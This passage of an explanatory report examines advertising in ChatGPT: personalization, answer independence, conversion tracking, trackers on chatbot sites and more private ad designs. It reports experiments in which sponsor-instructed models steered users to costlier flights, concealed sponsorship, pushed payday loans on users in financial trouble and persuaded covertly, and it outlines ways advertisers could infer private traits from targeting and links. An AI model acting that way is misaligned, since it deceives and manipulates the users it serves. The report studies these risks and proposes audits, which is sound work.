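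The disappointing US results don't show that contextual advertising fails in a chatbot. Personalization was probably on for most American users during this period, so the system could already use their past chats. The results may reflect poor matching, the novelty of the format or people who are still researching. Even so, advertisers who are losing money will ask for better targeting, and using more personal data is one way for OpenAI to provide it.

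### The missing experiment

No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare ads based only on the current thread with ads that also use a chatbot user's history. Comparing people who turned personalization off with people who left it on would not isolate its effect, because the two groups may differ in other ways, as with the Americans who opted out of behavioural ads. Comparing Europe, where personalization is not yet available, with the United States would have a similar problem, because click rates can differ between countries for other reasons. Click rates in Brazil are more than twice those in the United States, even though personalization is available in both.

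OpenAI could run a much better test, and may already have done so privately. It could ignore past chats when choosing ads for a small random group of users who have personalization on, then compare their purchases and the ad revenue they generate with those of other users who have it on. The result might still exaggerate the value of history, because advertisers could move their budgets to the other users, as they could in Google's cookie test. The comparison should also cover all conversations, including those without ads, to count the extra revenue when a profile lets OpenAI show an ad for hiking shoes beside a work email.

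## Can ads be kept from influencing answers?

OpenAI has promised that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls answer independence. To keep this promise, the company has built a firewall between its ad system and the model that writes answers. The firewall blocks ads from influencing answers but lets the ad system use conversations to choose ads. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" and then explained how it matches ads to conversations.

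The promise to keep ads from influencing answers protects the advice users get, but not their privacy. Someone who asks about running shoes should get the same recommendations whether or not a shoe company is advertising that day, but the ad system reads the question either way.

### How OpenAI describes the separation

The ad system has its own services, models and code, EconoTimes reports. It processes the conversation at the same time as the answer model, and none of its output goes into the text of the answer, according to Osmundson. If the ad system is slow or fails, the answer appears without an ad. This suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the choice of ad, since it would otherwise have to wait for that choice.

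This is again OpenAI's own account, but the mobile traffic that Buchodi recorded is consistent with it. Each ad arrived in the same data stream as the answer, but as a separate object with its own fields for the brand, headline, picture and link. This shows how OpenAI delivers the ad, but not what the answer model had read before it began to write.

The ad system also writes the short introduction that connects each ad to the discussion. For example, it might follow advice about Yosemite with a note that the user may need shoes for the trails. The introduction is meant to be neutral, but it appears just below the answer, so some users may read it as ChatGPT's own advice.

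### How ad revenue could still affect answers

OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Even if no individual ad influences the model, the advertising business as a whole could still change ChatGPT's answers.

Ads could influence answers through the way a company chooses between versions of its chatbot. Companies commonly test two versions on different users and keep the one with the better results. Suppose version A answers a question about mattresses fully, and the average conversation has four replies. Version B holds back some detail and offers to continue, and the average rises to six. If one reply in five carries an ad, ten conversations produce eight ads with version A and 12 with version B. A company that chose B because people used it more would also have raised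 its ad revenue by changing its answers, even though the answer model never received an advertiser's name.

Training could have the same effect. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) warns that a company could train or fine-tune a model to earn ad revenue, and that users could not detect this without access to the training process. It proposes independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who shape the model's behaviour. Separating the teams would help against deliberate favouritism, but it would not prevent the mattress problem, because both teams could be working towards the same usage target. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to raise ad revenue.

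#### Asking ChatGPT about an ad

The model that writes the answers does not normally receive the ads that a user sees. But a user can select "Ask ChatGPT" in an ad's menu, and OpenAI says this shares the ad with ChatGPT so that it can answer questions about it. OpenAI also says that advertisers do not influence these replies, but the conversation then includes material that the advertiser wrote or approved.

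A medical experiment suggests that seeing an ad can change a model's answers. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same patient cases with and without a labelled drug ad. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds*. The study covered 33 scenarios and 258,559 responses. According to Inc. Russia, the ad did not tell the model to recommend anything. In an earlier version of the study, the average shift was 29.8 percentage points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about two for Anthropic's.

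The models mostly resisted ads for inferior or unproven treatments. The ads influenced their choices when several treatments were reasonable, and people choosing running shoes or a hotel usually have several reasonable options too. Models that chose the advertised drug repeated about 53% of the ad's claims, but only about 30% of written responses mentioned the ad, according to HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026).

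ChatGPT users who ask about an ad know that it is there. The risk is greater later in the thread, when the ad may still be in the model's input but the user may have forgotten it. For example, a user might ask whether an advertised shoe is waterproof and then, ten minutes later, ask which shoe is best.

In September 2026 OpenAI also launched Sponsored Agents, which let users click on an ad to chat with an agent that represents the brand. AdExchanger reports that the brand decides what information the agent relies on, such as a product list or help pages. Answer independence can't mean much in such a chat, so users need to be able to tell easily which agent they are talking to.

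### How well can a model hold back sensitive facts?

The flow of information from conversations to ads also has a weak point. When ads personalization is on, the orchestrator may use only "nonsensitive" information from past chats, so users depend on OpenAI's models to identify and filter out sensitive information.

In *PrivacyBench*, Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models keep secrets when they have access to a person's records. They invented 48 people and generated almost 32,000 documents for them, including messages, purchase histories and chats with an AI assistant. Some documents contained secrets, each with a list of who was allowed to know it. In one example, a user tells a colleague about plans to resign and later asks the assistant to draft an email to a manager about "future goals". The assistant finds the earlier message and announces the resignation.

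Another language model then questioned each assistant for up to ten rounds, trying to extract a secret. Without an explicit privacy instruction, five assistants leaked secrets in 15.8% of conversations on average. An instruction to protect secrets cut the rate to 5.1%, although one model, Kimi K2, leaked slightly more often under direct questioning after receiving it.

The 15.8% figure is probably higher than the rate at which ChatGPT's ad system uses sensitive facts, which the test didn't measure. The ad system's orchestrator writes search queries. It doesn't talk to other people, such as the user's boss, and nobody questions it. OpenAI has also trained models to enforce its policies, whereas the assistants in the test had no special safeguards, and the people in the test were fictional.

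In another respect, the study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could understate the risk from ads, because it counted a leak only when an assistant revealed the whole secret. An ad system can misuse a secret without stating it. A query for "maternity trousers" would not count as a full disclosure of a pregnancy, but it would be enough to choose the ad.

The more useful result is that the software that searched the records fetched a document containing a secret in about 62% of conversational turns, and the privacy instruction barely changed that rate. Preventing a leak then depended entirely on the language model leaving the secret out of its answer. An ad system would be safer if it removed sensitive chats before the orchestrator could read them, but OpenAI has not explained in detail where in the process its filter operates.

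### What happens when a model has a sponsor?

Several experiments have tested what happens without a firewall by putting a sponsor's interests directly into a model's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants. The model had two flights to offer each user, one of which cost roughly twice as much but came from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour sponsoring airlines. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and picked the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that existing brand preferences would not distort the results.

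Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Recommendations also depended on the wealth the models inferred from a user's messages. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users whose messages suggested a privileged background and 49% of the time to disadvantaged users.

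In a second test, the user had already picked the cheaper flight and asked the model to book it. Many models still brought up the sponsored flight. When they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. They seldom hid the price, however, and the researchers found no false statements about the flights.

Most models responded to instructions to put the customer first, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep sponsors away from the answer model, because even a good instruction may not undo their influence.

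In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, including two that Wu and colleagues had used. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53%. When their instructions named payday lenders as sponsors, both OpenAI models also promoted one to a user in financial trouble in all 200 trials. In the flight test, when users first asked for a neutral comparison table, recommendations of the sponsored flight fell to 1% of trials for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models.

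None of this shows that ChatGPT favours its advertisers. Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues note that ChatGPT's ads are separate elements of the page, so these distortions of the text cannot yet occur there.

#### Do users notice?

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most informative test of this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. They secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored" and assigned each participant to one of five versions of the shop. Four versions had chatbots, which used five leading models.

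The table shows the average detection score. A participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
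| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first in a chatbot had little more effect than putting them first in a search engine. Selections of sponsored books rose sharply when the model tried to persuade people. Labels reduced these selections by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

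This is encouraging for ChatGPT's present design, in which the ad is separate and its introduction is supposed to be neutral. But if the ad system began to write persuasive introductions, a label on the ad might not protect users much, even though OpenAI could still truthfully say that ads do not influence the answers. The experiment only tested the choice of one inexpensive book in a single session, and people might be more careful when choosing a laptop or a loan.

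Ordinary quality tests would not necessarily reveal ads inside answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of chatbots with ads in their replies, found that instructing a model to include ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on some standard tests.

### How an outsider could test answer independence

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's code, but they can compare the answers people get on the free plan with and without ads, since the plan has an ad-free version. Paid plans are a worse comparison because they may differ in other ways that affect the answers.

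A researcher could open several dozen new free accounts and switch a random half to the ad-free option. With memory turned off, the researcher would use every account to ask the same shopping questions many times, in new threads and at about the same times. After removing the ads and their introductions, the researcher would calculate the share of answers in each group that mention each advertiser at least once. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of three AI search engines, uses this measure and calls it the "mention rate". It collected 19,200 answers, so an audit on this scale is feasible.

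The researcher needs the ad-free accounts because ChatGPT may mention advertisers more often than other brands even if they haven't paid for it. Famous brands are more likely both to appear in answers and to have money for ads. Answers can also influence ads, which is permitted. If ChatGPT recommends a brand early in a thread, the ad system may use that recommendation to pick the brand's ad. For the same reason, the researcher should compare all the answers from each group, not only the ones that came with ads.

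#### Randomness and sample size

Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question can produce a different list of brands each time. If ChatGPT mentions a brand in 35% of answers, two accounts that each ask once will differ on whether it appears about 45% of the time, with or without ads. A pair of screenshots therefore can't show whether ads influenced the answers.

The number of answers needed in each group is roughly

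n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the mention rate without ads and q is the rate with them. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Mention rate without ads | Mention rate with ads | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 47.6% | About 240 |
| 4.4% | 8.4% | About 580 |
| 4.4% | 5.4% | About 7,300 |

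The top row uses the rates from the drug-ad experiment, and an effect that large would be easy to find. The other two rows show why a subtler effect would be harder to find. Suppose an ad raises the chance that ChatGPT mentions its advertiser from 4.4% to 8.4%, but only a quarter of the answers carry that ad. The average across all answers is then 5.4%, and the test needs about 7,300 answers per group, compared with 580 if every answer carried the ad.

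The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but in practice they are not. A researcher can learn little about hotels from seven thousand replies to one question about shoes, so it is better to ask many different questions. OpenAI may also be testing different versions of ChatGPT on different users, so the audit needs dozens of accounts rather than two. A sensible first step is to compare two ad-free groups to see how much they differ by chance. A researcher who checks 100 brands separately should expect about five false alarms even if ads have no effect.

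Scoring can introduce larger errors than chance does. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify replies, but at first gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. With that setup, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original study implied about 65% for a comparable model. Anyone who publishes an audit should therefore publish the replies and the scoring code too.

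Counting mentions can also miss the bias altogether. In the book experiment, the tactics most strongly associated with sponsored choices were describing other books flatly and adding caveats about them. ChatGPT could treat an advertiser's rivals this way and still mention every brand as often as before. The audit should also record which brand ChatGPT recommends first and how favourably it describes the others.

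Even a perfect comparison of accounts with and without ads would miss any bias in the model they share. If OpenAI had trained that model in a way that favoured advertisers, both groups would get equally biased answers. A researcher would have to look for this bias by asking the same questions before and after each new model is released, and checking whether brands that advertise gained more mentions than equally popular brands that don't.

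### The audits so far

Nobody appears to have published a test of ChatGPT with an ad-free control group. The closest study is by SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software. The company gave ChatGPT 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States on 23 July 2026 and received ads on 12,974 of them (26%), according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

ChatGPT mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of responses and cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63%, according to Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts*. These low figures make it unlikely that ads routinely get advertisers into the answer. Ads could still have a smaller effect, because the rate without ads is unknown and might be 4.4% or 3%. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* notes that all its results come from the ad-supported part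 of ChatGPT's audience, so they include no ad-free users for comparison. About one in seven ads had no connection to the prompt, and ChatGPT would have had little reason to mention those advertisers anyway. SE Ranking did not publish its list of prompts, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly.

Shopping data are less direct evidence. Kaiser and Schulze, the marketing researchers who compared ChatGPT ads with Google search ads, also found that visits to online shops from ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations fell by about 6% to 8% after ads began, according to Kommersant's *ChatGPT не дружит с рекламной выручкой*. The remaining visitors were as likely to buy as before. The simplest explanation is that some people clicked on an ad instead of a link in the answer, which would not break OpenAI's promise. ChatGPT might also have begun to include fewer links. Comparing the number of links in answers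 to the same questions, in accounts with and without ads, would help distinguish these explanations.

The Mount Sinai researchers suggest that developers test their systems with and without ads. OpenAI's free plan already includes users who see ads and users who don't. OpenAI could settle much of the question itself by turning ads off for a random group and comparing millions of answers, which could reveal differences far too small for an outside audit to find.

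## What passes between the chatbot and its advertisers?

OpenAI's second promise about ads, conversation privacy, is that advertisers do not see chats and OpenAI does not sell them user data. There is no public evidence that ChatGPT's ad system has ever sent an advertiser the text of a chat. But the promise does not rule out every exchange of information. Advertisers send OpenAI customer lists and purchase records, and when someone clicks an ad, the advertiser can often guess what that person was discussing.

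### Customer lists

An advertiser can create a custom audience by uploading a list of up to five million email addresses or phone numbers, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI also accepts Google advertising IDs, which identify Android phones to advertisers. The ChatGPT users who match the list become the audience.

The advertiser can then show a campaign only to these people, hide it from them, or change its bid for them. A running shop might hide its ads from people who bought shoes last month and double its bid for people who bought a pair 14 months ago.

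Bid changes can decide an auction. In the earlier example, ad A's advertiser bid $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and lost, because the ad's score of 2.0 was below ad B's 2.4. If A's advertiser multiplies its bid by 1.5 for past customers, the bid becomes $7.50 and the score 3.0, so A wins. Two people can therefore have the same conversation and see different ads because only one of them is on the advertiser's list of past customers. OpenAI allows multipliers from 0.1 to 10.

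Advertisers can upload contact details as they are or hash them first. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that is hard to turn back into the original. The same email address always produces the same string, so OpenAI can hash its own users' addresses and look for matches. Hashing gives some protection to people on the list who don't use ChatGPT, because OpenAI never receives their addresses in readable form. It hides nothing about the people who match. The protection is also weak for phone numbers, because a computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers in minutes.

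OpenAI deletes the uploaded file after processing it, usually within 24 hours. Campaigns still need the audience after the file is deleted, so OpenAI must keep some record of which users are on which advertiser's list. That record may reveal little about a user if the advertiser sells shoes, but it reveals much more if the advertiser is a debt adviser or a divorce lawyer. The promise of conversation privacy does not cover this information, because it passes from the advertiser to OpenAI.

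#### The 404 Media test

*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number* (Cox, 2026) describes two ads that Cox, a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media, bought in ChatGPT in October 2026 to see how the system worked. Both ads warned users that ChatGPT wasn't private and linked to an article about contractors who read people's chats. In the context hint, Cox asked for people who were discussing privacy, the privacy of ChatGPT, or current technology. Cox published a screenshot of one of the ads running in ChatGPT.

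The test showed that almost anyone can place an ad beside a chosen kind of conversation. *ChatGPT Ads Target Your Phone Number, Email* (Cox, 2026) explains that the test did not cover custom audiences because the reporter did not use anyone's personal data. The article's information about customer lists comes from the upload options, OpenAI's help page and the company's replies.

Cox, who notes that Meta hashes raw contact details when an advertiser uploads them, asked whether OpenAI does the same. OpenAI repeated that advertisers can upload raw or hashed data but did not say whether it hashes the raw data.

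OpenAI told Cox that an advertiser needs at least 25,000 matched users before it can target ads to an audience or adjust its bids for one. If four in ten addresses on a list belong to ChatGPT users, the advertiser would need 62,500 addresses. Advertisers can still use shorter lists to keep people from seeing their ads, according to the article. Under an earlier version of OpenAI's help page, advertisers couldn't use small lists at all, so the company seems to have relaxed the rule for exclusions.

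Even a rejected list may reveal whether a particular person uses ChatGPT. *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*, an advertiser's account of trying the tool, describes messages saying that the uploaded list had no matched users and was "too small". If the no-match message disappears when one person matches, an advertiser could check a single address by uploading it alone.

### What the reports contain

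Advertisers receive aggregate figures, which Search Engine Journal lists as views, clicks, spending, click-through rate, average costs per click and per thousand views, and conversions. OpenAI says in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) that advertisers get these figures without access to individual conversations.

Google gives its advertisers more detail than OpenAI does. For searches in AI Mode, its reports include a search term that is Google's "best approximation of the user's intent", according to Search Engine Journal. A shoe shop might learn that its ad appeared for something like "marathon shoes for wide feet". In ChatGPT, the shop would learn how many people saw its ad and how many clicked on it, but not what they wanted.

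Seeing an ad in ChatGPT also appears to send nothing directly to the advertiser. In the mobile traffic that Buchodi recorded in April 2026, the ads' pictures and logos loaded from OpenAI's own servers. On many websites, an ad's picture loads from an outside server, which receives the viewer's IP address.

### What happens after a click

A click sends the user to the advertiser's site, where OpenAI does not control reporting. Conversion measurement then links the click to any later purchase. Buchodi captured both sides of this process and found that it depends on click tokens, encrypted strings that only OpenAI can read in full.

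Each ad came with four tokens. One appeared to guard against forged clicks, one probably logged that the ad had been shown, and one travelled with the ad's own data. The fourth, called "oppref", connects the click to what the user does next:

1. The user taps the ad, and the link carries the token to the advertiser's page.
2. The page loads OpenAI's conversion pixel, which is a small program for reporting what visitors do.
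3. The pixel saves the token in a cookie that lasts 30 days.
4. When the visitor looks at a product, the pixel reports this to OpenAI and includes the token. It can report a purchase in the same way.
5. OpenAI matches the report to the original click and adds any conversion to the advertiser's totals.

If someone clicks an ad for running shoes on 1 March and buys them on 25 March, the purchase can therefore still count as a conversion. The shop can learn almost nothing about the person from the token, because its only readable part is the time OpenAI created it. In one case, OpenAI created the token 95 seconds before the browser opened the page of the hardware chain Home Depot.

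Advertisers send OpenAI far more information than they get back. A shop sees a sale only as part of a total, while OpenAI can learn that a particular click led to a particular purchase. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, OpenAI's privacy policy allows advertisers to send it purchase data but does not specify what kinds. OpenAI presents measurement mainly as a service to advertisers, but it also said in its May announcement that stronger signals help it show more relevant ads.

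#### Two further routes

Advertisers can also report purchases from their own servers through the Conversions API. Branch, a company that measures marketing for apps, says in its documentation that it takes the token from the ad's link and attaches it to every event it sends to OpenAI for that user. An ad blocker that stops the pixel from loading cannot stop these reports, because they travel directly between the companies' servers.

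On phones, OpenAI has a second way to see what users do. The ads that Buchodi captured opened inside the ChatGPT app instead of in the phone's usual browser. A company can see which pages people visit in its app's built-in browser, even if those pages have no pixel. If a user clicks on a hotel ad, reads the cancellation terms and leaves without booking, the hotel might report only the visit, but OpenAI could see every page the user opened. The traffic shows that OpenAI can do this, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI records.

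### How a click can disclose a topic

Advertisers usually add labels to their links so that they can tell which ad brought in a visitor. These labels can reveal the topic of the conversation. In Buchodi's traffic, a link to the ticket seller Gametime in a conversation about basketball contained the words "nba" and "playoffs". A link to the travel company GetYourGuide in a conversation about tours of Beijing contained "beijing003".

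OpenAI had not told these companies anything about the conversations. The companies wrote the link labels themselves, before anyone clicked, but a visitor who arrives through the "beijing003" link has probably been asking about Beijing. OpenAI's tool can also add the campaign, ad group and ad numbers to each link automatically, according to PPC Land.

The same method works for topics more sensitive than basketball and Beijing. Suppose a career-coaching company runs an ad with the context hint "people preparing to leave their job" and gives the ad its own link. The linked page offers a free salary guide in exchange for a name and an email address. When someone fills in the form, the company can record these details along with the link, which suggests that the person probably intends to resign.

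The guess isn't certain, because hints only guide the matching. In an invented example, an ad gets 10,000 views, 6,000 of them from people who are preparing to leave their jobs. If 2% of these people click and 0.5% of the others do, the ad gets 120 clicks from the first group and 20 from the second, so about 86% of the visitors are preparing to leave. The context hint helps bring their share to 60% among viewers, and the difference in click rates raises it to about 86% among visitors.

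How much this matters depends on what the ad says. If its headline is "Leaving your job?", anyone who clicks knows what they are revealing, and they would reveal the same thing by responding to that ad on a billboard. The problem is worse when the headline is "Free salary guide" and only the hidden hint mentions resignation. A user could then give their name without realising that the advertiser already knows the topic from the link.

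OpenAI automatically chooses which page an ad links to, and this could add to the disclosure. If the coaching company has one page about resignation letters and another about promotion, the company can learn something about a visitor from which page the system chose, even if no advertiser wrote a revealing hint.

#### What a minimum audience size prevents

The computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova described attacks of this kind in 2010, using Facebook's ads. If an advertiser aims an ad only at people with a private trait, anyone who clicks has probably revealed that trait. Korolova also showed that an attacker might not need a click. The attacker could target one person with details such as age and workplace, precisely enough that nobody else qualified, and then add the private trait to the targeting. If Facebook then reported that somebody had seen the ad, the person had the trait.

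OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 people blocks the simplest version of the second attack, in which an employer uploads one worker's email address, adds the hint about leaving a job, and waits for a view to appear in the report. According to OpenAI's help page, the minimum applies after any exclusions, so an advertiser also can't target one person by including a list of 25,001 people and excluding 25,000 of them.

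Location targeting may leave another gap. An advertiser could fill most of a list with people in one country and run the campaign only in another, where just a few people on the list live. The help page requires a recount after exclusions but does not mention one after location limits. OpenAI may do this recount anyway. Even if it does not, the attack would be unreliable, because a worker who saw no ad might not have used ChatGPT that week, or another advertiser might have won the auction.

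The minimum doesn't protect against the coaching company's ad, which doesn't use a list. Adding random noise to the reports wouldn't help either, because the name comes from the form. OpenAI could reduce the risk by rejecting hints about sensitive intentions or removing labels from links, but removing labels would make it harder for honest advertisers to measure their campaigns.

An advertiser could also learn about a large group without identifying anyone in it. Suppose a company has 60,000 employees, and 30,000 of them use ChatGPT with an address that the company holds. The company could aim the resignation ad at its own staff. The report wouldn't name anyone, but a sharp rise in views after a pay freeze would suggest that more employees were asking about leaving. Views are a rough measure because budgets and competing bids also affect them, but the company would still learn something its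 staff had told only a chatbot.

### What a business learns from its Sponsored Agent

Sponsored Agents are brand chats that run inside ChatGPT and open when a user clicks certain ads. The furniture retailer Wayfair is testing the format, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT ad format*.

Wayfair apparently can't read the chat, though it could on its own site. According to Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*, businesses receive the themes of conversations, not the transcripts. OpenAI's Benji Shomair called these themes "the only insight provided today". He was discussing the free version, known as a business agent, but said the agent behind the paid version "should be the same".

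OpenAI builds and runs the agent, and businesses cannot supply their own. When the customer is ready to pay, the agent sends them to the business's site.

A Sponsored Agent therefore gives a business less information than its own website would. A shop can keep everything a customer tells the assistant on its own site, such as that a sofa is too expensive and has to fit a small flat. When the customer tells a Sponsored Agent the same thing, OpenAI keeps the conversation, and the shop may learn only that sofa sizes are a common theme. The customer has more privacy from the shop, but OpenAI gets a detailed record of how people decide what to buy. An advertising executive at the agency Zeno Group told Digiday that retailers want to collect such data through their own sites.

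Themes reveal little about any one person when thousands of people use an agent. But if only one person used it on Tuesday and the shop received one order that day, the shop could link the themes to that customer. According to Digiday, OpenAI says it may withhold low counts from the dashboard that shows businesses how often they appear in ChatGPT. The same precaution would make sense for themes.

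Businesses may also want more than themes. In August, MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an early version of the agent that "captures leads", meaning it collects contact details from possible customers. Farhad Divecha, who runs the marketing agency Accuracast, told Digiday that advertisers could use the format to identify people who need to speak to a sales representative. For that to work, the agent would have to pass on a phone number or email address, and probably the reason for the call. Shomair did not mention such a handover. If OpenAI allows it, users should see exactly what the agent will pass on before they agree.

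### Trackers on chatbot websites

Third-party trackers, which are separate from the ads, can also send information from a chatbot's website to other companies. These small programs run on most commercial websites, where they count visitors, record errors or measure how well the site's own advertising works. The companies that receive this data do not necessarily advertise in the chatbot, and the trackers also run on chatbots that show no ads.

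OpenAI advertises its own products on other companies' platforms. EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow* reports that the company may share limited identifiers, such as those in cookies, with marketing partners for this purpose. OpenAI says it does not share conversations with them.

Two studies measured what trackers on chatbot websites receive. Jazlan and colleagues used one sensitive message, "pregnancy test near me". *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) tested more sites in May 2026, with a longer series of actions on each. On general chatbots, these actions were asking about the weather, asking for a dentist in a new chat, and then switching between the two chats.

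| | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites tested | 20 popular chatbots | 25 general chatbots and 17 for health, law or education |
| Sent readable messages to trackers | 3, all to Microsoft Clarity | 9 |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | Not counted separately | 21 |
| Sent chat addresses or identifiers to outside companies | 15 | Not counted separately |

Microsoft Clarity is a session-replay tool, which records what appears on a page so that designers can see how people use it. On three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, it recorded the question about a pregnancy test, parts of the answer, and the user's name and email address, which the page displayed.

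Chat titles can leak through the title of the web page. A chatbot typically gives each conversation a title that summarises the user's first message, and many sites also use it as the page title, which tracking programs routinely collect. On a news site this would be a headline, but on a chatbot it may be "Dentist recommendations" or something far more personal. Bekos and colleagues conclude that the trackers capture this information inadvertently, because they work just as they do on any other site.

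A leaked chat title is more damaging when a tracker can connect it to a person. Bekos and colleagues found that 13 general chatbots leaked titles or messages, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to trackers. By their figures, at least eight of the 17 specialist sites also leaked titles, and people go to those sites specifically to discuss subjects such as anxiety or immigration.

The test by Jazlan and colleagues found milder results for the best-known chatbots. ChatGPT sent an outside company an identifier for the chat but not the message itself. The identifier lets the company recognise the same chat again. Claude, which has no ads, sent the user's name and email address and a keyword from the message to Intercom, which provides its customer-support window. Anthropic's privacy policy lists many of the outside companies it uses, whereas the policies of Genspark, SeaArt and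 ChatOn did not mention Clarity.

Gemini and Meta AI sent nothing to third parties in this test. This offers limited reassurance, because Google and Meta run two of the world's largest advertising businesses and have less need of an outside company to measure their users. Duck.ai, a chatbot from the search company DuckDuckGo, also contacted no third parties, and it removes users' IP addresses before passing their questions to the companies that run the models.

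Both studies covered only websites, so the phone apps may behave differently. They also cover only a few weeks in spring 2026, and companies can remove trackers quickly. Jazlan and colleagues suggest simple fixes, such as keeping users' words out of page titles and hiding chat text from session-replay tools. Private modes also seem to help. Seven of the chatbots in their study had one, and no third party received the message, the title or the user's identity from chats in that mode.

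## What would a more private design look like?

A chatbot company could sell ads while learning less about its users. It could give its ad system less text, choose ads on the user's own device, or run the whole process inside hardware that its own staff cannot inspect. Researchers have worked on such designs since at least 2010, and browsers use some of them. No chatbot that carries ads appears to have adopted one.

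Most of these designs come from the web, where an ad network has no need to know which pages a person reads. A chatbot company's model, however, has to read a conversation to answer it. If the company moved only the choice of ads to the user's phone, its servers would still receive every message. But the change could keep a long-term profile off those servers and keep conversations away from outside companies that help fill the ad space.

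The table lists the designs roughly in order of how much they can hide from the company that sells the ads.

| Design | What picks the ad | What reaches the ad seller | Used for ads so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic label | The seller's servers | One broad topic | A search engine does something similar |
| Selection on the device | The user's device | Clicks, and sometimes broad interests | Yes, in one browser since 2019 |
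| Browser interest groups | The browser or an ad company | A few broad interests | Yes, until Google withdrew them |
| Private retrieval | The user's device | The fact that someone fetched an ad | Apparently only in research |
| Trusted execution environment | Software that the seller cannot look inside | Whatever that software lets out | Only to match customer lists |

### Passing on only a topic

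The simplest design gives the ad system a topic label instead of the conversation. Software running alongside the answer model reads the latest message, picks a label from a fixed list and sends only that label. The ad system returns an ad and deletes the label.

The list can be fairly long. Google's list had about 600 interests when Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues described it in *Adnostic* (2010). One label from such a list carries about nine bits of information, little more than a computer uses to store a single letter. For the user who wants wide marathon shoes under $120, the ad system would learn only "athletic shoes".

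A fixed list of topics also protects users when a filter misses a sensitive conversation. If the list has no topic for pregnancy or debt, the ad system can receive only a listed topic such as "clothing" or "banking".

A more private design that uses only a topic label would make ads less relevant. *LERA* (2026), a study of ad selection in chatbots, tested requests that each had one right advertiser in a pool of candidates. Matching by embeddings alone did worse than a method that added a language model, because people change their minds, rule things out and leave requirements unstated. A topic label leaves out all of these details.

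Deletion is essential because 300 labels stored under one account would amount to a profile like those DoubleClick kept. Removing names from stored chats is no substitute. Zaman and Garimella found that the remaining text still reveals personal traits.

Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, sells search ads on a similar principle. Its ad chief, Jean-Paul Schmetz, says in AdExchanger's *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads* that it uses only the query and the user's country. That is enough to choose an ad for someone who types "buy lipstick", but it would work less well in a chatbot, where people often spread a request over several messages.

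### Choosing the ad on the user's device

Adnostic, which its designers built as an extension for the Firefox browser, keeps the user's profile away from the ad network. It works in four steps:

1. The browser infers the user's interests from the pages they visit and stores the result locally.
2. When the user opens a page with ad space, the network sends about 20 ads that suit the page, each tagged with a topic.
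3. The browser downloads all 20, so the network cannot tell which one it wants, and shows the ad closest to the user's interests.
4. The browser reports the view in encrypted form.

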